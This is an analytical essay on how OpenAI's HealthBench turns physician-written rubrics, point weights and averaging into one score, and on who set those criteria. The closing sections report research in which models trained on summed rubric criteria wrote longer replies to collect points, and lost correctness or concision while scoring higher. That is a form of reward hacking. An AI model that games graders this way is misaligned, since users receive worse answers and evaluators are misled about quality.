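# HealthBench's physician-written rubrics as a way of aggregating expert values

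## HealthBench and the problem of combining expert judgments

HealthBench is a benchmark that measures how well large language models respond to questions about health. OpenAI released it in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a user, either a layperson or a health professional, each ending with a message from the user. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second language model scores that reply by checking it against a list of statements that physicians wrote for the conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, and the lists contain 48,562 distinct statements.

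OpenAI wanted HealthBench's scores to carry medical authority. It held that such tests should reflect the standards and priorities of healthcare professionals, according to Fierce Healthcare's launch report, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthBench-Psych* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use the benchmark as the core of the health testing in their model reports. HealthBench's 262 physicians do not share one set of priorities, so the benchmark is also a procedure for combining many experts' views of a good answer into one number.

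### From examinations to rubrics

Earlier medical benchmarks mostly took their questions from examinations. MedQA, for example, includes 12,723 four-option English questions from the United States medical licensing exams (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, *Medmarks*, 2026). Grading such a test requires only an answer key. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates healthcare AI, said in comments carried by Fierce Healthcare that by 2025 the leading models were scoring close to 100% on the multiple-choice sets, which made the sets less useful for measuring improvement.

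The format also leaves out much of what happens in a consultation. An exam question supplies the relevant findings and includes the right answer among its options. Someone typing into a chatbot may forget to mention a pregnancy or a second medicine, and the best reply may then be a question. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, suspected that a licensing exam would not expose how their own product, a clinical assistant built by the company Synduct, might fail in practice. The assistant had answered 95.4% of licensing-exam questions correctly in an internal test, and it scored 0.68 out of 1 on the harder part of HealthBench. Both figures come from the vendor, and the first is a share of correct answers while the second is a share of points, so the gap shows only that the newer test left more room for improvement.

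Free-text replies are harder to grade. Warner and colleagues list the older methods: paying people to read the replies, which is slow and expensive; counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer, which goes wrong when one text uses "heart attack" and the other "myocardial infarction"; and computing a similarity score with software that encodes little knowledge of the world. A rubric removes the need for a reference answer. Physicians break the quality of a reply into separate statements that a grader can mark as met or not met. They do this once, and a language model can then grade any number of replies.

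### One conversation and its rubric

A real example appears in Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, a paper on training models with rubrics. The user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The user is fairly sure that it is not an emergency and wants to know how to fix their posture. Three of the statements for this conversation are, in shortened form:

- +9: gives direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture
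- +6: advises less texting and more calling
- −5: does not advise seeking professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness worsen, or if numbness develops

The full list of statements for a conversation is its rubric, and each statement is a criterion. The number attached to a criterion is its point weight, from −10 to +10. A negative weight marks a fault, so a good reply leaves that criterion unmet. Suppose a model suggests two stretches and holding the phone at eye level, but nothing else. On these three criteria, it earns 9 points, misses out on 6 and loses 5, for a total of 4. Adding a sentence about seeing a doctor if the fingers go numb would raise the total to 9. HealthBench then divides the total by the highest total a reply could earn.

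In OpenAI's version, the model grader is GPT-4.1, one of the company's own language models. It judges each criterion separately, receiving the conversation and that criterion and returning a short explanation with a verdict of true or false. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, reports that the median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria, so a typical score rests on about 11 verdicts.

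OpenAI grouped the criteria by axis, the kind of quality each one tests, and the conversations into seven themes, or types of situation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the page that documents the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria test completeness, meaning that the reply contains what the user needs, and 33% test accuracy. Another 16% test context awareness, which covers reacting to the user's circumstances and asking for missing details. The remaining criteria test communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%).

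| Theme | What the reply has to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Fit the advice to local diseases, resources and norms | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Hedge where symptoms or evidence are unclear | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Match the language to a layperson or a clinician | 919 |
| Context seeking | Notice that key information is missing and ask for it | 594 |
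| Emergency referrals | Recognise an emergency and steer the user to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Write or summarise clinical documents | 477 |
| Response depth | Give the right amount of detail | 360 |

Neither label identifies a branch of medicine. To study how models handle mental health, Flathers and colleagues therefore had to screen all 5,000 conversations by content, and their clinicians selected 610 of them.

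The benchmark has three versions, the largest of which contains all 5,000 conversations. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 that OpenAI selected for their difficulty; o3, among the strongest models at the time of release, scored 32% on it. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses 34 consensus criteria that OpenAI defined beforehand. OpenAI applied a criterion to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians judged it appropriate.

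### Value aggregation

Value aggregation means combining several people's judgments of what is good or important into one standard or score, as elections and skating juries do. The same judgments can produce different results depending on the method. Suppose three physicians give the warning about numbness 10, 3 and 2 points. The average is 5 and the median is 3. If they instead vote on whether the warning deserves more than 5 points, it loses two to one and might be dropped from the rubric.

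Averaging estimates of a fact has a different justification from averaging judgments of importance. If ten nurses guess a patient's weight by eye, their errors tend to cancel, and a scale can show how close the average came. The average of 10, 3 and 2 may be a fair compromise between three views of how important it is to mention numbness, but nobody can check it against a true value.

HealthBench contains both kinds of judgment, often in the same rubric. Ravichandran and colleagues list some of the criteria for a conversation with a clinician whose haemophilia patient has a large bleed into a joint. The team has already given the patient clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences, and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It earns 8 for recommending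 more clotting factor with a specific dose, and 7 for mentioning intravenous fluids. Synduct's assistant mentioned the fluids but neither specified a dose of clotting factor nor told the clinician to call for help, so it scored −3.

The correct dose of clotting factor is a factual matter that physicians can check against trials and dosing tables. A criterion that a reply should urge the user to get help in its opening sentences is evaluative. Evidence is relevant to it, since delay can kill and hurried people skim, but someone must also decide how to weigh speed against explanation and how many needless alarms to accept for each one that is needed. Two physicians who accept the same evidence can still disagree about this without either making a factual mistake.

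Factual criteria also have this problem once they carry weights. Even if the dose and the fluids are both beyond medical dispute, the 8 points for one and the 7 for the other are not a medical finding. One could try to derive the points from the likelihood and severity of the harm each omission might cause. The likelihood is an empirical question, but whether a crippled joint is worse than a longer stay in intensive care is not. The same problem appears on a small scale in the neck-pain rubric, which gives 6 points for the advice to text less and deducts 5 for leaving out the warning signs. A physician who worries more about a rare compressed nerve would reverse that order without disagreeing about the medical facts.

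Weights in this style of benchmark explicitly state how important each criterion is. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written rubrics for professional reasoning that includes legal work, uses the same range from −10 to +10 and labels weights from 8 to 10 "Critically Important" and those from 4 to 7 "Important". Dropping the weights would not help, because equal weights also express a priority by treating every criterion as equally important. Zheng and colleagues, whose benchmark gives each case 30 equally weighted criteria, concede that this fails to capture how much clinical errors differ in severity. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for putting one element ahead of another. It instead generates its criteria from clinical practice guidelines, the formal recommendations that professional and public bodies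 issue.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify the wording of the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative corresponds roughly to evaluative in the sense used here. By majority vote, 70.3% were normative. This figure is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their individual estimates ranged from 70.6% to 91.2%. It also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which OpenAI designed around behaviour such as hedging and referral. The thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations may well contain more plain medical content. HealthBench's axes can't replace such a count, since even completeness depends on someone's view of what a user needs to hear.

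### Where HealthBench combines or replaces judgments

Between a physician's opinion and a published score lie five points at which OpenAI's procedure merges judgments or puts something else in their place.

1. Choosing the people and the situations. OpenAI recruited the physicians, who had practised in 60 countries. They listed types of situation, and a language-model pipeline turned those into most of the conversations, as Warner and colleagues recount. The rest came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a Google collection of common health searches.
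2. Writing and weighting the criteria. For each conversation, physicians decided which features of a reply deserve a mark at all, and how many points each is worth.
3. Voting on the consensus criteria. Here several physicians judged whether a ready-made criterion suited a conversation, and the majority prevailed.
4. Automating the grading. GPT-4.1 takes the physicians' place in deciding whether a reply meets a criterion. OpenAI tested it against 60,896 physician judgments.
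5. Averaging. The points for one reply collapse into one score, and the mean over all conversations becomes the headline result. Since every conversation counts equally in that mean, global health, with its 1,097 conversations, has about three times the influence of response depth, with 360.

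## Who wrote the criteria, and who had no part in them

OpenAI first decided that physicians would write all the criteria. The weights, votes and averages that come later can apply only to what those physicians supplied. A nurse on a telephone advice line might have given 9 points to something that no physician thought to mention, and no method of combining the physicians' judgments would recover it.

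### The 262 physicians

OpenAI counted 26 specialties among the 262 physicians. Its May 2025 report also names contributors, and Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication for American hospital managers, identified 13 of them who work for health systems in the United States, including UCSF Health, Stanford Health Care, Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai. Becker's was looking for American affiliations, so its list cannot show what share of the panel is American.

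An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review in January 2026 that many of the 260 physicians who had helped develop ChatGPT Health had also taken part in HealthBench. So some of the same people advised OpenAI on a health product and helped write a test it uses to measure its models. If they prefer a certain kind of answer, a model built to give such answers will do well on the benchmark, whether or not other physicians would prefer them.

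Inspect Evals describes the group as "262 physicians across 60 countries". Fierce Healthcare describes them more precisely as physicians who have practised in 60 countries, so a surgeon who trained in Lagos, spent a year in Geneva and now works in Boston could add three countries to the total. Even if each physician had worked in only one country, 203 of them could come from the same country and one from each of the other 59. An even split would put four or five in each country. Inspect Evals doesn't give the numbers per country that would show how evenly the physicians were spread.

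An even split among countries would not obviously be fair either, since it would give Malta as many physicians as India. A panel proportional to population would draw about a third of its members from India and China, and one proportional to chatbot use would differ from both. Each rule has some merit, so anyone who calls the panel representative has to say which one they mean.

The 262 physicians did not write every rubric together. Spread evenly over the panel, the 5,000 conversations come to about 19 per physician, so the rubrics depend a good deal on who happened to get which conversation. In the format that Inspect Evals documents, each criterion has its text, points, and tags for axis and theme, but does not identify the physician who wrote it or give their specialty or country. Someone who has only the rubrics therefore cannot check whether, for instance, physicians who have worked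 where scanners are scarce give fewer points for recommending a scan.

### Where the conversations came from

The physicians also influenced what the conversations were about, because most came from a pipeline that started with situations the physicians had listed. For example, a physician might list a parent who asks about a baby's fever without giving the baby's age, and the pipeline would then write what the parent says. Inspect Evals advertises "real conversations" but later calls them realistic, which is the accurate word for the ones this pipeline produced. In a description quoted by Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI says the conversations cover several languages and a range of lay and professional personas, and that it selected them for difficulty.

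Patients had no part in writing the conversations or judging the replies. The closest thing to their own words is the Google collection of health searches, and a search query contains little of what someone would tell a nurse. The adversarial conversations concentrate on the failures that physicians think to look for. A physician is likely to test whether a model misses a dangerous drug interaction, but perhaps less likely to test whether a frightened person could take in a correct reply.

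### The mix of conversations as a set of weights

Since every conversation counts equally and belongs to one theme, the headline score $S$ is the same as a weighted mean of the seven theme averages:

$$S = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{5000}\, S_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of conversations in theme $t$, and $S_t$ is a model's average score on them. Global health and responding under uncertainty together account for 43% of the weight. Expertise-tailored communication accounts for 18%, context seeking for 12%, emergency referrals and health data tasks for just under 10% each, and response depth for 7%.

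Suppose two models do equally well on five of HealthBench's seven themes. Model A averages 0.70 on emergency referrals and 0.50 on global health, and model B does the reverse. B's overall score is about 0.025 higher, only because global health has more than twice as many conversations. If the themes counted equally, the models would tie, and a hospital most worried about missed emergencies would choose A.

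Inspect Evals lists the theme shares but doesn't describe a vote on them like the one on the consensus criteria. OpenAI selected for difficulty, so there is little reason to expect the shares to match how often people ask each kind of question, which is one way unequal shares could be defended. Anyone who dislikes the weights can calculate a different score from the theme averages, though users of Inspect Evals' software have to turn that breakdown on.

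Medical topics are also weighted implicitly, by the number of conversations about each. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in BMJ Mental Health, used a classification from OpenAI to identify 332 conversations on mental health. Flathers and colleagues found 610, so even the size of the topic depends on who defines it. Of the 332, about 89 (26.8%) concern postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crises, five (1.5%) eating disorders and three (0.9%) psychosis.

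The fifteen conversations on suicidal crises are 0.3% of the benchmark. A model that fell from a perfect score to zero on all of them would lose 0.003 overall, too little to notice. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* also compares mental health scores with overall scores on a sample of 500 conversations, and the differences ranged only from −0.034 to +0.047. That is fairly reassuring about mental health as a whole, but much less so about suicidal crises, because they carry little weight in the mental health average too, with six conversations on postpartum depression for each one on a suicidal crisis.

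### The case for relying on physicians

Medical training is most useful for spotting dangerous answers that look fine to everyone else. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a paper on a clinical question-answering system from the company TietAI, describes a request to translate instructions for a patient to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. A model could turn these into a clear, friendly leaflet that a lay reader would have no reason to suspect, but patients with a fever or infectious diarrhoea should not take loperamide.

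Physicians find many such faults. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) summarises a study led by Rachel Draelos, published in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026, in which 16 physicians rated 888 chatbot answers. The answers came from four systems, each given the same 222 questions, which were written to resemble those of real patients in internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics. The physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, and 5% of Claude's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. These figures support the claim that physicians recognise harm, but because all the raters were physicians, they don't show how many of the unsafe answers a careful layperson would also have caught.

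Physicians can also be sued or lose their licence over their advice, so they have reason to think through how a patient might act on what they say. This accountability does not obviously extend to HealthBench. A patient harmed by a chatbot would struggle to hold anyone to account for giving a criterion 3 points instead of 9. Fear of blame can also distort judgment. If patients sue over missed diagnoses more often than over needless appointments, physicians may award more points for "see a doctor" than patients would want.

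Using only physicians was also practical. OpenAI needed people who could write criteria about clotting factor and newborn fevers, and members of a single profession with common training are easier to recruit and check than a mixed panel. All of these reasons are strongest for factual criteria. They are weaker grounds for having physicians alone decide how much detail a worried person can use, or how many false alarms are tolerable.

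### The case for patients, nurses and carers

Warner and colleagues note that HealthBench focuses mostly on patient-facing conversations, in which the patient or a relative has to understand the reply and act on it. A physician can judge that a cough needs an examination within two days, but the patient knows whether they can get an appointment in that time, afford to lose a day's pay or leave a disabled parent alone. A carer who gives someone eight tablets a day knows which instructions are practical at home. Nurses see what happens after the consultation, when patients ask them what the doctor meant.

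Health service planners have argued about this for much longer than benchmark builders have. In Hindustan Times' *World Mental Health Day* (2026), the clinical psychologist Vandana Prakash lists things that a patient's experience can reveal but a policy on paper misses: waiting times, appointment scheduling, stigma, and life on psychiatric medication. The psychiatrist Kavita Arora adds the perspective of carers and calls such experience "complementary knowledge". Stephan Rabie, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, is more critical in Daily Maverick's *Lived experience can connect the healthcare dots when it gets a say* (2026), arguing that programmes are too often based on what practitioners think people need rather than what people say they need.

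These speakers were talking about mental health services, during the week of an awareness campaign about lived experience, and none of them tested what patients would add to a rubric. Still, Rabie's complaint fits HealthBench's completeness criteria, for which physicians alone decided what the user needs.

Patients' judgments also have weaknesses. Someone who hopes that a lump is harmless may prefer a reply that agrees, and a benchmark that rewarded replies for agreeing would be dangerous. The patients with time to volunteer for a panel may also differ from the people who type symptoms into a phone at night. Physicians alone could write the factual criteria, with patients joining them to write those on tone, detail and the threshold for sending someone to hospital. However, that threshold is partly a factual question, because it depends in part on how likely the illness is.

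The best evidence of how much patients would change the criteria would come from an experiment in which patients and clinicians judged the same replies separately. Draelos's study had only physicians as raters. A study by Ryan Raimi of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues, described in TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, had lay readers. Nearly 2,000 participants read messages between a therapist and a hypothetical client with depression. The researchers told two of the four groups that the therapist was human and the other two that it was a chatbot. Although the messages were identical, the participants who believed they came from a chatbot overwhelmingly found them judgmental.

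TechTarget gives no effect size, and the participants were reading someone else's exchange rather than seeking help. Still, the result is awkward for any rubric that tests empathy through wording alone. A grader would mark "acknowledges the user's distress" as met whoever sent the message, but these readers responded differently depending on the sender. Some participants explained that a chatbot's sympathy seemed insincere because it has never lived through isolation, whereas a physician might read the same sentence as an example of good bedside manner.

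### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI has since released two related benchmarks, and it chose the contributors differently each time. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, tests models on the consultations, documentation and medical research that clinicians do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians wrote the conversations, and about a third come from red teaming, in which they deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and kept 525.

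A physicians' panel suits this benchmark better than it suits the original, because here the users are clinicians and the judges are their colleagues. But physicians produced the test, and OpenAI released it together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which The Decoder says is also open to pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications. A pharmacist may have different questions about a prescription than the physician who wrote it.

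OpenAI kept about one conversation in 29 and favoured hard ones, over-representing the hardest by a factor of 3.5. If these had made up a tenth of the original pool, they would make up 35% of the benchmark. This selection leaves more room to measure improvement, but it makes the score less representative of the quality of everyday answers. The Decoder reports that in a separate test before launch, physicians tried 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate, while the same product scored 59.0 out of 100 on the benchmark. Rubric points and safety ratings measure different things, so selection explains only part of that gap.

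The mix of specialties also affects a system's overall score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco ran an early version of their system on HealthBench Professional, and it scored 0.743 on nephrology and 0.243 on ophthalmology. Both figures are rough, because the benchmark's 525 tasks cover more than 20 specialties, with about 25 tasks each on average. Even so, the system would have scored noticeably higher on a benchmark with more nephrology tasks and fewer ophthalmology tasks.

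MentalHealthBench followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) credits more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI reports in *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* that they were psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. For each conversation, two specialists wrote criteria independently and a third reviewed them. The specialists weighted the criteria by clinical importance, again from −10 to +10.

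All 1,215 conversations are synthetic. Emergencies make up 28.3% of them, other severe cases 18.2%, and non-acute cases 53.5%. A model that handles crises badly will therefore lose far more points here than on the original HealthBench. OpenAI's researchers caution that the mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, so these shares are weights that OpenAI chose.

This time OpenAI also consulted users. Diario TI reports that 44 adults from 16 countries took part, all of whom had used AI for emotional support or help with their mental health. They gave their views only on non-acute conversations, which make up about half of the benchmark's subject matter. OpenAI's researchers concluded that such views complement professional judgment but cannot replace clinical and safety guidance. The specialists wrote the criteria, and Diario TI does not report that the users' views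 changed any criterion or score.

Keeping them away from the emergencies makes sense, because a reply that feels considerate may still fail to get a suicidal person to help. But people who have survived such a crisis could say whether the reply would have made them call a helpline or close the chat. The specialists' authority also seems weaker on some criteria than on others. They judged clinical accuracy but also, according to Diario TI, qualities such as empathy and respect for the user's autonomy. Some of the synthetic users are aged 13 to 17, and the 44 adults could speak for that age group only from memory.

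## How criteria and point weights become one score

Once the model grader has marked each criterion as met or not met, the rest is arithmetic. HealthBench adds up the point weights of all the criteria that a reply meets, including the negative ones, and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k p_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Inspect Evals illustrates the formula with a rubric for a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. The rubric is probably made up, since it uses a "safety" axis that HealthBench doesn't have. Its four positive criteria total 22 points. Two negative criteria deduct 8 points for fabricating clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A reply that meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one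 scores 1. If it also fabricates clinical information, it scores 14/22, or 0.64. A reply that meets both negative criteria and no positive ones scores −0.45.

The benchmark score is the mean over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Inspect Evals' version clips only this mean, so a single reply can keep a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode clips each reply's score instead. A model that scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.6 on another averages 0.1 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second, where a harmful reply counts as no worse than a blank one. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares 22 models on a set of medical benchmarks, clips only the final mean for HealthBench Professional, following that benchmark's own procedure. This makes Inspect Evals' account more plausible for the original HealthBench too.

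The score also depends on whether a physician words a criterion as a merit or a fault. In the neck-pain rubric, the reply that earned a total of 4 points scores 4/15, or 0.27. If the physician had given 5 points for including the warning signs instead of deducting 5 for leaving them out, the same reply would score 9/20, or 0.45. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that avoids this. It gives credit for every fault a reply avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so both wordings give 0.45. However, a blank reply to the woman with diabetes would then score 10/32, or 0.31, because it contains no fabrication or jargon.

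It is unclear whether a weight of 9 is one physician's opinion or an agreement among several. Neither Inspect Evals nor Zheng and colleagues, who compare HealthBench's design with that of their own benchmark, ClinConsensus, report how many physicians wrote or reviewed each rubric and its weights. For ClinConsensus, a second physician reviewed every case. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each case took 8 to 16 hours to write and 2 to 4 hours to review.

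### Two physicians and two answers

The number of physicians matters because physicians can weight the same criteria differently. In an invented example, a user asks about a headache that has lasted three days, and two physicians assign different point values to the same four criteria.

| Criterion | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urges the user to see a doctor | 9 | 5 | 7 |
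| B: gives full detail on causes and treatment | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| C: uses plain words | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D: alarms the user needlessly | −5 | −8 | −6.5 |

Answer X tells the user in plain words to see a doctor but is needlessly alarming, so it meets A, C and D. Answer Y explains the possible causes and treatments fully and plainly but doesn't urge a visit, so it meets B and C.

| Answer | Physician 1's weights | Physician 2's weights | Averaged weights |
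|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7/15 = 0.47 | 0/15 = 0 | 3.5/15 = 0.23 |
| Y | 6/15 = 0.40 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

Physician 1 prefers X and physician 2 prefers Y, so a vote would be a tie. Averaging their weights makes Y win, because physician 2 puts Y ahead by 10 points while physician 1 puts X ahead by only 1. Y would still win, by 6.4 points to 6.3, if nine physicians shared physician 1's weights and only one shared physician 2's.

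There is a case for letting one physician overrule nine, even if it seems unfair. The nine barely care which answer the user gets, whereas the tenth thinks answer X is worthless, perhaps after seeing patients panic over harmless headaches. A vote would ignore how strongly each of them feels. But averaging makes sense only if a point means the same to everyone. If the tenth physician simply tends to give harsh penalties, the average will reflect that habit rather than a stronger objection to X.

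If a single physician wrote each rubric, the averaging would happen only when HealthBench takes the mean over conversations, not within a conversation. Suppose physician 1 wrote the rubrics for half of the headache conversations and physician 2 for the other half. A model that always answers like Y would score 0.53 and one that always answers like X would score 0.23, the same as if the two physicians had averaged their weights. But a user whose conversation went to physician 1 would still have a rubric that favours X.

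*GAPS* objects that HealthBench's weights lack a stated rationale, and also argues that replies in different conversations may be held to different, subjective standards. If a criterion is worth 9 points in one rubric and another is worth 5 in a second, a reader can't tell whether the second situation is less serious or the second physician was less worried.

*GAPS* tries to solve this by sorting its guideline-based criteria into tiers. Merits are must-have, should-have or nice-to-have, and faults range from irrelevance to critical errors. This makes the ordering easier to check. A guideline may establish that a patient must have a certain scan and that a leaflet about the scan is optional, but not how much more the scan should count. *GAPS* still needs a number for each tier before it can add them up, so it gives better reasons for the order of the criteria than for the differences in their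 point values.

### What a point is worth

HealthBench divides the points a response earns by the rubric's total positive points, so 5 points are worth 0.5 in a conversation where that total is 10 and 0.1 where it is 50.

Without dividing by each rubric's maximum points, a conversation with a 100-point rubric could contribute ten times as much to the mean as one with a 10-point rubric. Dividing also cancels out differences in how generously physicians assign points. A physician who assigns 3, 6 and 9 points to three criteria and a colleague who assigns 1, 2 and 3 to the same criteria will produce identical scores.

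The drawback is that a criterion's value depends on how much else the physician wrote. A rubric might give 10 points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and 10 points for other advice, making the ambulance advice worth half the score. If a more thorough physician adds another 30 points for details about causes, tests and recovery, the ambulance advice is worth only a fifth, though this physician may care about it just as much. A 10-point penalty also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.2.

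### Making up for a dangerous omission

Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring "compensatory", meaning that points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Enough correct detail in a reply can therefore make up for a safety failure.

Physicians can guard against this with large weights. In the haemophilia conversation, one criterion rewards telling the clinician to call for help and another penalises leaving it out, a difference of 20 points. On the four criteria described earlier, a reply that recommends the right clotting factor and fluids but never mentions calling for help scores 5/25, or 0.20, while one that only tells the clinician to call for help scores 0.40.

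But this protection depends on the rest of the rubric. If the rubric had contained another 20 points for correct detail, a knowledgeable reply that earned them all but never mentioned help would score 25/45, or 0.56, and the reply that only called for help would fall to 0.22. The physician would have had to foresee this when choosing the weights.

*GAPS* deals with the problem by adding a veto. Its formula otherwise resembles HealthBench's, with credits minus penalties divided by the available credit, but any critical error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug or an incorrect dose, sets the score for that question to zero. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has the same kind of rule for its open-ended cases. The veto affects some models much more than others. In *GAPS*'s tests on lung cancer questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made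 almost no critical errors, while Claude Opus 4's rate rose from 3.3% on factual questions to 25% on questions with incomplete evidence. The 25% is a rough figure because there were only seven such questions.

A veto works best when everyone agrees which errors should give an answer zero, as physicians probably would about a tenfold overdose. In the headache example, physician 1 might want a veto for failing to urge a visit and physician 2 for frightening the user, and the two vetoes together would give both answers zero. A veto also makes the model grader's mistakes much more harmful, since a single one can reduce an otherwise excellent reply's score to zero.

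### A minimum number of criteria

ClinConsensus has a different safeguard, which gives no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria. An answer that meets $n$ of a case's 30 criteria scores

$$c = \frac{\max(0,\; n-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine of 30 criteria scores zero, one that meets ten scores 4.8%, and one that meets fifteen scores 28.6%. A plain average would give these answers 30%, 33.3% and 50%.

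Zheng and colleagues based the threshold on physicians' performance. They asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which the researchers rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. Zheng and colleagues say the threshold isn't a universal standard of clinical safety, and it would be hard to treat it as one when so many physicians' answers fall below it.

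Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. Their ranking was the same either way. The threshold therefore adds no information about which model is best, but it might help show how often answers are too thin to be useful.

The researchers worried that models could earn easy points for generic things such as disclaimers and politeness while missing the substance of a case. Models met generic criteria 60.2% of the time and case-specific criteria 38.8% of the time. Generic criteria alone could have reached the threshold in roughly half of cases, but only about 1% of the passing answers in those cases had no case-specific content, so this kind of compensation seems rare. The threshold does little to prevent dangerous advice from passing, because an answer can meet twelve criteria and still recommend a fatal dose. Zheng and colleagues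 leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Priorities set by counting

HealthBench has no explicit rule for how much accuracy should matter compared with, say, clear communication. The balance depends on the number of criteria of each kind, their weights, and which rubrics they appear in. Completeness has about five times as many criteria as communication quality (39% of criteria against 8%).

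These percentages are shares of criteria, and the shares of points could differ. If communication criteria had twice the average weight of the others, they would make up about 15% of the points instead of 8%. But if weights are similar across axes, a model could lose every communication point and make up for it by earning about an additional fifth of the completeness points.

The numbers may reflect a belief among physicians that completeness is about five times as important as communication, or they may reflect which criteria are easier to write. A physician can list eight things that a reply about a fever should mention, and each becomes a criterion. It is harder to write eight separate criteria about whether a tired parent could follow the reply, even for a physician who thinks this matters most.

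A model can improve its score substantially while communicating slightly worse. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team at the South Korean internet company NAVER trained a medical model. The version that answers without extended reasoning improved from 22.95 to 41.87 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard. Its score for context awareness rose by 27 points, completeness by 24 and accuracy by 9, while communication quality fell by 3. The fall was small, and communication quality had less room to improve because it was already at 73 before training. Still, users who care mainly about clarity could not have told from the overall score that the model had become slightly worse for them.

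### The effect of length

A longer reply has more chances both to meet positive criteria and to make mistakes, but it loses points only for mistakes that a physician thought to list. The scoring therefore favors replies that mention everything that might be relevant.

The NAVER team measured this effect while training its model, comparing two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the grader judged each criterion separately and the team combined the judgments using the weights, much as HealthBench does. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall score. After 200 training steps, the model trained on separate judgments wrote answers about twice as long as the other model's. It met 89.6% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, compared with 72.9% for the other model, and scored higher on both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional.

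The team then adjusted the scores for length, and the order reversed.

| Training reward | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts, added up | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall score | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The team suggests that a grader giving an overall score stops raising it once a reply is good enough, whereas a sum keeps growing with every extra criterion the reply meets. This is plausible, and it counts against adding up criteria at all. But the team trained most of its configurations only once and used GPT-5-mini as the grader, so the exact numbers might change with more runs or a different grader.

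Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI found a similar problem. They trained a small language model using rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Strong language models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged without them. Training had mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had got worse. The rubrics came from another collection and had no negative weights, so HealthBench's penalties might have prevented some of this. Patients or physicians might also have disagreed with the language models' judgments.

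Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained with human-written rubrics averaged 425 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 683 before training. In ClinConsensus, length had almost no correlation with the share of criteria met (0.038). Its correlation with the threshold score was 0.056, rising to 0.212 after controlling for the model and the case. Length therefore seems to give ordinary answers a modest advantage, but the advantage can become very large when a developer trains a model to collect points.

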